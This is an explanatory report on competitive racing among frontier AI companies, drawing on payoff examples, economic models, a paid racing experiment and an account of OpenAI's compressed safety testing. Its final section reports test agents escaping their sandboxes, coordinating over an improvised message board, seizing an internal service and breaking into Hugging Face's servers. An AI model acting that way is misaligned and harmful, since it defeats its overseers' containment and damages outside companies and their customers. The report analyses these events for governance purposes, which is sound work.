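# Governing AI companies to prevent races that ignore risk

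## Why competing AI companies move faster than they think is safe

In an AI race, companies, or the states behind them, each try to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The leading competitors include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; and Meta. They are called frontier companies because they build frontier models, AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Competition usually serves customers well, but moving fast leaves engineers less time to test a model's dangerous abilities, secure it against theft, and work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. In a race to the bottom, each company cuts this safety work because it expects its rivals to do so. The cuts raise the outcome risk, the chance that a system causes serious harm once a company has trained it, used it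 internally or released it.

Many people at the companies competing to build AI think the race is going too fast. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed. *Pacing the Frontier* says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company, as Gold reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

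The signatories did not all want the same thing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Still, people at competing companies had signed the same description of their predicament.

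### Where the pressure comes from

The reward for reaching key AI capabilities first is large, or at least companies believe it is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) compares AI development to a "winner-take-all" contest, in which the first company to reach a key capability gains market share, the best researchers, more data and the power to set industry standards. Each of these advantages helps the company reach the next capability first. Politicians also describe AI as a contest to be won. Donald Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, The New Indian Express). This belief can drive behaviour even if the actual prize is less lopsided.

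When an AI company moves too fast, the harm falls largely on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, where the harm to the victims never enters the developer's accounts. The part of the danger from a company's speed that falls on others is called a hazard externality. A company that delays a release for more testing, by contrast, loses market share to less cautious competitors, while the benefit goes to society at large.

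Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, call this a moral hazard. They surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. On average, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as before, and at about 7% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. These figures are opinions, and "catastrophic" outcomes included a loss of $100 billion as well as a million deaths. The fall of about ten points was among the largest for any of the 24 risks in the survey. Experts may think racing is unusually treatable, or the fall may be large only because the starting figure was high.

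Investors also push companies to move quickly. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash with little to restrain them, and notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a $30 trillion market while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Elon Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Companies that raise money by promising growth look like they are breaking that promise if they slow down. A company that falls behind also risks losing the researchers it would need to catch up.

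Companies also race because they believe a less careful rival will build the system anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that declining to build advanced AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". A company that believes this expects that stopping alone would leave the danger in place and give up any influence over it. The reasoning can be sincere and even correct. But every company in the race can use it, because each can describe the others as the careless ones, and it makes fear of the danger less of a deterrent than it should be. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Fortune (2025), pointed out that the chief executives in the race had themselves said that whoever wins has a significant probability of causing human extinction.

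### Two companies and a prize of 100

A small example shows how sensible people can reach a result that none of them wants. Companies A and B compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If they move at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one is fast, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Moving fast also risks a catastrophe that would leave both companies with nothing. The probability of catastrophe is zero if both are careful, 10% if one is fast and 20% if both are.

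Each company's expected payoff is its share multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens. If only one company moves fast, it gets 90% of 90, which is 81, and its careful rival gets 90% of 10, which is 9. If both move fast, each gets 80% of 50, which is 40.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 50, B 50 | A 9, B 81 |
| A is fast | A 81, B 9 | A 40, B 40 |

If B is careful, A gets 81 by going fast and 50 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 40 by going fast and 9 by being careful. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both go fast and get 40, although each would have gotten 50 if both had been careful. This happens even though neither company is reckless or mistaken about the risk. Formal models of racing add complications such as a head start for one side, but the problem arises without them.

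Fear of catastrophe does little to slow companies down. Even if A thought that rushing carried a 40% chance of ruin, its expected payoff from rushing against a careful rival would be 54 (60% of 90), compared with 50 if it were careful too.

The table also leaves out losses to people outside the companies. Suppose a catastrophe would cause the public a loss of 1,000. Each company that switches from careful to fast gains 31 for itself but adds ten percentage points of risk, and so imposes an expected loss of 100 on outsiders, called the hazard externality. Making the company pay for the damage afterwards may not deter it, because the catastrophe would also destroy the stake it would pay from.

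A penalty for going fast works better if it applies before any disaster. Going fast gains a company 31 whether its rival is careful (81 minus 50) or fast (40 minus 9), so any penalty above 31 makes care the better choice in both cases. But the penalty has to apply to both companies. If only A faces a penalty of 40, A will be careful and B will go fast. The risk of catastrophe falls from 20% to 10%, but A ends up with 9 instead of 40, while B gets 81. The remedy is a limit that applies to every competitor at once, so that no company falls behind by obeying it.

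### Can competition reward care?

Amodei's answer to the race to the bottom is a race to the top, in which safer practices win a company staff, customers or reputation, so rivals copy them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Amodei reports that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

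In the two-company example, suppose that customers and recruits who prefer the careful company reduce the fast company's share of the prize from 90. Care becomes the better choice for both companies once that share falls below about 55.6, since 90% of 55.6 is 50. The market would therefore have to erase nearly all of the advantage of speed. That may happen for practices that are cheap and easy to see, but it looks much harder for a long delay. Grey and Segerie also doubt that customers can judge AI safety well enough to reward it.

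Most of the evidence for the race to the top is testimony from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has a stake in the answer. Karpf stresses that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Amodei concedes that commercial pressure towards the bottom "is very real". He also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that this company's lead speeds up the whole field.

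### From the company to the team

Engineers feel competitive pressure mainly through launch dates. Grey and Segerie write that when a competitor announces a breakthrough, other companies feel pressure to respond with their own releases and often cut short planned safety evaluations.

Suppose a rival's release persuades executives to launch a model in two weeks instead of six, when the safety team needs four weeks for its tests. Nobody has ordered less safety, but the product team has targets for users and revenue that a launch helps to meet, while the safety team has only half its results and a suspicion that the model is dangerous. If the safety team can advise but not block the launch, an executive must weigh a delay that will certainly hurt the company against a harm that may never happen and would fall mainly on outsiders. The testers also now have to show that the model is dangerous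 to delay the launch, when before they had to show that it was safe for the launch to go ahead.

A company's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards it then requires. These frameworks seldom specify who decides whether to release a risky model, and the table of them that Bengio and colleagues compiled is more informative about safeguards than about who decides. One exception is NVIDIA, a chip maker that also develops models and scores their risk from one to five. At level four, the leader of the business unit, who presumably has an interest in releasing the product, gives approval. An independent committee decides only at level five.

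Accounts from inside the companies fit this picture, though they are individual views. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned in autumn 2026. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care the work needs, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Both could be true if Robinson and the company disagree about when it needs to slow down.

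People at these companies also admire speed. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, a former employee praises the company for making decisions quickly and going "all in" once it chooses a direction. A safety team at such a company may be working against its colleagues' idea of good work as well as against deadlines.

The problem is not confined to OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", as Tech Brew (2026) reported. Sharma's letter did not give a specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, so it is weak evidence about racing. The researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew wrote that Hitzig feared the "economic engine" the company was building would weaken its pledges about how the ads would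 work. That pressure comes from the pursuit of revenue, and it would exist even without a close competitor.

### Four kinds of restraint and four questions

Proposals to slow the race take four forms, and public debate often confuses them with one another. A principle is a statement of what developers ought to do, such as "do not let capabilities outrun safety". A company rule turns a principle into instructions for a company's own staff, and the company can usually rewrite it. An agreement among rivals commits several competitors to the same limit, but it can fail if one of them cheats, and Amodei warns that some forms of coordination on pace are legally difficult without government support. A law binds every company within its reach, whether or not the company agreed to it, and a state can punish those that break it. But borders limit that reach, and major legislation typically takes years,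 while AI capabilities, as Bengio and colleagues point out, improve from month to month.

The form alone does not tell anyone whether a measure will work. A law may require only paperwork, and a company rule may stop a training run. It is more useful to put the same four questions to every measure:

1. Does it limit speed? A duty to publish test results may be valuable, but a company can publish alarming results and carry on at the same pace.
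2. Does it bind rivals? In the example, a penalty on A alone left A with 9 and B with 81.
3. Can outsiders check it? If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty in the example has to exceed 62 to have the same effect as a certain penalty of 31.
4. What does a breach cost? If the answer is less than the gain from going fast, a company that cares only about its payoff will pay up and go fast.

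Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Some of these frameworks would limit the speed of development. Under OpenAI's, the company must halt further development at its highest risk level until specified safeguards are in place, and under Meta's, the company is to stop development at the equivalent point. But each framework covers only the company that wrote it, no standardised external audits exist, and most commitments of this kind remain voluntary.

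It is still largely unknown how much difference such measures make. Bengio and colleagues report "limited evidence" on the long-term effectiveness of leading developers' voluntary safety measures, and cite a study that found earlier voluntary commitments were fulfilled unevenly. In February 2026, they judged the first laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, in the European Union and California, too recent to assess in detail. Part of the difficulty is that companies publish little about how they apply their own safety frameworks, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise or quietly dropped it.

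## Economic models and an experiment on racing

The example of two companies competing for a prize of 100 was simplified. A real race may have five competitors, nobody may know who is ahead, and a company that slows down this month can speed up again the next. Economists have built models with these features, and in July 2026 two researchers reported an experiment in which they paid people to race each other. The models show what follows from an assumption, so a reader can see which assumptions the alarming results depend on, but they cannot forecast what OpenAI or Google will do.

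### Ability, care and hostility

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

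A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that expects a rival to do terrible things with AI has an e close to 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, since a team can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. If a team lowers s slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The price is more danger in the races it would have won anyway, which is one race in n if there are n teams. Gain and price balance at s = μ/(e × n). So twice as many teams, or twice the enmity, means half as much safety. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take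 every precaution.)

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own ability, and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any ability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases risk because a team that learns it is weak cuts safety to stay in contention, whereas it would have chosen a middling level if it didn't know its ability. When abilities are public, the strongest team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so two evenly matched leaders take almost no precautions.

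Both results have exceptions. With μ = 5, e = 0.5 and teams that know only their own ability, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. When μ and e are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's abilities than to know only their own.

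Teams in this model choose once and never react to each other, so knowing about a rival can only help a team decide how much safety to give up. Information has a quite different effect in models where companies can respond to what they see.

### From computing power to the probability of catastrophe

The 2013 model also leaves out calendar time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds it and compares how long three companies would take to get through a "takeoff period" when racing and when bound by a common rule, a limit that applies to every competitor at once. The period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

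Each company in the model has a stock of compute (chips, data centres and electricity) that doubles every six months. It divides this among customers, capability research and safety research. In the racing case the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Each company chooses only its capability share, x, and keeps it for the whole period. Safety stays at 5% and customers get the rest.

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. Its monthly growth depends on how productive research is and on how much compute K goes into it:

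growth of F = productivity × √(x × K)

Four times the compute only doubles the pace. Productivity rises tenfold over the period, because better models speed up research on their successors. At full speed the companies take about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and three to cover the second.

The danger is a hazard rate: the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Part of it, h, comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accrues every month. Another part, k, comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows, and it accrues with each gain in capability. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that shrinks both:

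hazard rate = (h + k × growth of F) × e^(−S)

A year of safety research at the baseline share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H). The formula uses an exponential because a catastrophe can happen only once. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and P of about 11%, slightly below 12% because some of the later risk falls in worlds where the catastrophe has already happened. For the full-speed race, H is about 1.39, so P is 75%.

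Delay has two opposite effects on H. It gives the companies more safety knowledge by the time they reach each level of capability, but they also live with dangerous models for longer. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would never help, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

### Why the racers do not slow down

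At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by 0.083, or 8.3%. Whether a company accepts the delay depends on what it would lose by waiting.

Under a common rule, all three companies arrive together, so delay cannot change who wins the commercial prize. A month's delay then costs the industry only the interest on its later profits, 0.25%, and the rule extends the delay until another month would remove no more danger than that. A racing company accepts a month's delay only if it removes 8.3%, 33 times as much. Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 come from interest and 0.5 from the hazard externality, because each company counts only its own third of the hazard it creates. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize, in which a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

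Gan then removes these forces from the race to see the effect of each. The 37-month figure below follows from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
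| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06% is less extreme than it looks, because a stock of compute that doubles every six months grows nearly 2,900-fold in 69 months. If the common rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most a year, the takeoff takes 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47%.

The share of the gap between 75% and 6% that the contest explains depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that takes only a third of the danger into account treats every gain from speed, including the better odds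 of winning, as if it were three times as large. When Gan assumes a 25% probability of catastrophe for the full-speed race, the contest explains 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second. The average is then 44%, which makes the externality the larger influence on average.

Gan's hazard externality is also narrower than the one that matters to the public, because it covers only harm to the other two companies' stakes. The model's common rule is the pace that maximizes the three companies' combined value. A government that counted everyone's lives might want an even slower pace, or a faster one if it put a high value on getting the benefits early.

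### How much of this Gan assumed

Gan took four of the model's inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which offered them as judgments. They are the 18 months, the number of companies, the 75% probability of catastrophe, and a 40% probability of catastrophe if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan added the assumption that a year's pause would also result in the 40% probability. The model calculates the 69 months from these inputs and from further guesses about how quickly safety research produces results.

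Gan assumed that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, calculated that interest and the hazard externality could not justify that much, and set the strength of the contest to make up the difference. It is therefore unsurprising that the contest turns out to matter. The exercise shows how strong the lure of winning would have to be to make companies race this hard if the danger were this great, but it does not measure how strong the lure is.

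For some inputs, no contest strength makes the model fit. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, the same danger is packed into less time, and rushing through it considerably reduces exposure. A company whose rivals put 50% into research would then do better by either almost stopping or going at full speed. The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. The danger is then too small to keep companies at 50%, and they would exceed it even with no prize for speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a figure of 5% to 10%, but argues that the model's probability should be higher because the surveys do not ask about a full-speed takeoff. Someone who thinks the true figure is 5% should not use this model to blame the race on the contest.

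A longer takeoff changes the results less. If the race takes 36 months instead of 18, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months, and the probability of catastrophe under the rule is 4%.

### One company's restraint, and everyone's publication

Gan finds that if only one of the three companies adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction achieved if all three adopt it. A milder restraint does only slightly better in proportion. If one company cuts its research share to 10%, the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do, which is 30% of the reduction.

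When one company holds back, its rivals may not slow down at all. The prize becomes easier for them to win, and whether they relax or push harder depends on how large it is compared with what a company keeps if it loses. In Gan's baseline, these effects cancel when the restraint is small, so rivals respond only to drastic restraint. A voluntary pledge by all three companies to slow down would fail because, at the slow pace, each could still gain a great deal by quietly speeding up.

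Requiring more safety work without limiting speed reduces risk less than it first appears to. If every company must spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the racers respond by raising their capability share from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4%.

Gan's oddest result is that publication would have the same effect as the common rule. If all three companies published their capability findings immediately, they would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too. Each company's research would advance the shared frontier by a third as much and add a third as much to the shared danger. Because the fraction is the same for both, each company would weigh benefit against danger as the industry as a whole does, which results in the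 69-month pace.

This is consistent with the finding that teams race harder when they know one another's abilities, because those teams cannot use their rivals' work. If companies share findings instantly, no company can keep a lead. Publication in practice would fall well short of instant sharing, because companies would keep some research to themselves and a delay of a few months would restore part of the head start. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model, could also read whatever appeared. This is the main practical objection to the idea.

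### Does it matter how many companies compete?

In Gan's baseline, two racing companies put 11% of compute into research and reach a 53% probability of catastrophe. Three companies put in 50%, and four or five put in all the compute not used for safety work, which raises the probability to 81%. As the number of companies grows, each one bears a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take customers from.

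Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks, and each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more companies, more of it goes into speed, and the danger rises.

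Their most striking result is that when the number of companies exceeds a critical level, each can expect to lose from the arrival of AGI, but they race anyway. Below that level, a company can expect to gain. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. An executive might therefore warn of disaster and keep building without being a hypocrite.

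Whether extra resources improve safety also depends on the critical number of companies. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the money on safety, but above the critical number it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in reducing the number of competitors, and in a cautious public project that might lead private companies to take more care.

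They are also more hopeful than Gan about one company acting alone. In their model, if a company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's baseline, the rivals slow only part of the way. The more hopeful result depends heavily on the commitment being convincing, and a company can usually rewrite its own rules.

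More competitors do not increase the danger in every model. In Polborn (2025), an earlier model by a member of the same team, two competitors are enough to create the danger, and further ones make the race less reckless. Gan's result is weaker if each new company adds its own fixed amount of danger. Companies may then do less research as their number grows, although total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five. A second competitor therefore makes things worse in both models, but the effect of a fifth differs between them. Mergers are also a weak tool in Gan's model, where going from three companies to two lowers the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, compared with 69 for the common rule.

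### When companies can hide their progress

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any moment and react to each other. They assume that the safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with, rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. When that company is above it, both companies face a shared risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

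Suppose the threshold rises at half the companies' top speed. If both companies race instead of keeping level with it, their profits grow faster, by 0.5 per unit of time in one of the paper's examples. If the hazard from racing is below 0.5, racing is the only stable outcome, and the companies are better off, though the public may not be. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up more, 1 per unit of time. If the hazard is above 1, a company does better to slow down even if its rival never does, so racing by both is not a stable outcome.

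When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable. With a hazard of 0.9 and a level start, a company earns 0.40 if both pace for every 0.34 it would earn if both raced. But a leader that slows down in the hope that its rival will follow earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, if the rival races regardless. Each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and both can get stuck racing when they would both rather slow down.

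Pacing lasts in this middle range because a company that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same, but this deters a company only if the rival would notice. AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a company builds a capability and when its rival sees it. If the threshold rises at 60% of top speed and the delay is six months, a company that switches to top speed gains a lead worth 2.4 months of full-speed work before its rival reacts, and keeps that lead. For hazards in the middle range, pacing can fail if the delay is too long. Below that range pacing fails however open the companies are, and above it pacing survives any delay.

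This turns the question of whether outsiders can check a measure into the more exact question of how long rivals take to find out that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening that delay with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. But what the evaluators learn would have to reach the rivals, or at least someone who could act on their behalf. The model also assumes that both companies know where the safety threshold is. In practice, they might agree to stay below it but disagree about whether they had.

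Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied companies that can stop but never restart. If companies learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, they can end up racing forever, which makes disaster certain. They also race to disaster, whatever their true intentions, if each thinks it fairly likely that the other is a fanatic who would never stop.

More transparency does not always help in this version. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each company loses little by waiting to see whether its rival stops first, so neither wants to go first. Detection has to become faster still before both are willing to stop at once. The case for transparency is therefore strongest when it is nearly immediate. Smaller improvements may or may not help, and the models give little idea of where real companies fall on trust and detection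 speed.

### Paying people to race

Models assume that people work out their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people actually do. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each played a company in a technology race against one anonymous competitor.

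In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and players could not plan for the last round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

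The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Losers faced no setback. For players who never change their choice, the rules imply these average earnings:

| Maximum setback risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival |
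|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 |

A player who stays Safe against an Unsafe rival gets about 5, so Unsafe was the better choice at a 10% maximum. At maximums of 60% and 90%, two Safe players did far better than two Unsafe ones.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the others. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They had also preregistered a prediction that a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict Unsafe choices, and it did not. They added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest difference.

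The other findings are exploratory: the researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed. The clearest is that people copied their rivals. In a regression on 2,888 decisions, a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing it next, which would move someone from a 50% chance to about 70%. The estimate is smaller in other versions of the analysis. In the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, players who had just chosen Safe had only about a third higher odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen it, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers also warn that these are associations, since each choice depends on everything both players have done before.

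The finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But this effect is only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern reverses, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. This may be because their Unsafe choices had put them ahead. "Falling behind drives unsafe development" is a fair hypothesis to take from this experiment, but it is not yet established.

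A twenty-minute game with a £2 prize cannot show how large any of these effects would be in a company. The players had no investors, no safety team that could object, no reputation to protect and no way to talk to each other. They also knew the exact risk, which nobody building advanced AI knows. More important for the argument about racing, a setback hurt only the winner, so the experiment contains no hazard externality and tests only the incentive to win. A player facing a 90% risk could even do better by losing. In the models, losing is no protection because one company's catastrophe also ruins the others.

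The experiment and the models agree on imitation. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, haste is the best response to haste and restraint can be the best response to restraint, and the players in the experiment behaved roughly that way. There is also some agreement about laggards. When each team in *Racing to the Precipice* knows only its own ability, the weaker teams cut the most safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the trailing company races to catch up even while the leader waits.

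The models and the experiment differ on how danger affects racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard ends the race. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated that when the maximum risk was 90%, the best of the strategies they compared was to start Safe and then copy the rival. But the players in their experiment were no more careful at 90% than at 60%. The players may not have thought the odds through for such a small prize, and executives with more at stake might. If executives do not, convincing companies that the danger is greater than they believed would slow them less than the models suggest, and their rivals' conduct would matter more.

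## OpenAI under pressure to ship, 2024 to 2026

The public record of how OpenAI works under competitive pressure is fuller than for most companies. Former staff have complained about the company, newspapers have reported on its testing, and since July 2026 it has published long accounts of its own failures. These sources give good detail on what people did and when, but much less on why they did it.

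### Shorter tests, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the launch date before the safety staff ran their tests, and that the staff squeezed the work into about a week. The tests were new and checked whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. According to the Post, the company invited employees to a launch party before anyone knew the results. An unnamed employee told the newspaper that "we basically failed at the process."

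OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but that the company was rethinking how it ran them. In August 2024 OpenAI published its rating of the model, "medium", the highest level its policy allowed it to release. By the company's own rating, then, the rushed launch did not break that policy. But executives had already decided to launch, with a date fixed and a party planned, so a bad result would have had to overturn their decision.

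Jan Leike resigned in the same week as the launch. Leike had co-led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, and OpenAI had promised that team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. In a public statement, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but had made the complaint before then, and Altman did not dispute it.

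In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, when they had once had months. One person who had tested GPT-4, its 2023 flagship, said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both accounts could be accurate, because automation speeds up the tests a company already knows how to run but helps much less in finding abilities that nobody has thought to look for.

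### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious failure came during a safety test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well two models could find and exploit security flaws in software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Both ran as AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards used in its commercial products because it wanted to know what they could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed-off computer environment called a sandbox.

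Many of the agents found ways to contact one another and reach the internet. Between July 10 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August 26 technical report. Hugging Face said the agents also accessed five customer datasets, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

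OpenAI did not know about any of this until a week after it had happened. Its staff had come across parts of the problem several times before then:

| 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
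| June 27 | A security alert led responders to the cybersecurity test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
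| July 19–20 | A new alert led staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face; it went public on July 21 |

The alert of June 27 came two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The decision to restart on July 7 is harder to defend, because by then staff knew that agents had taken over a service inside the test environment. Staff had fixed the flaw the agents used but did not understand that the agents had been cooperating. The agents found another way out on July 8.

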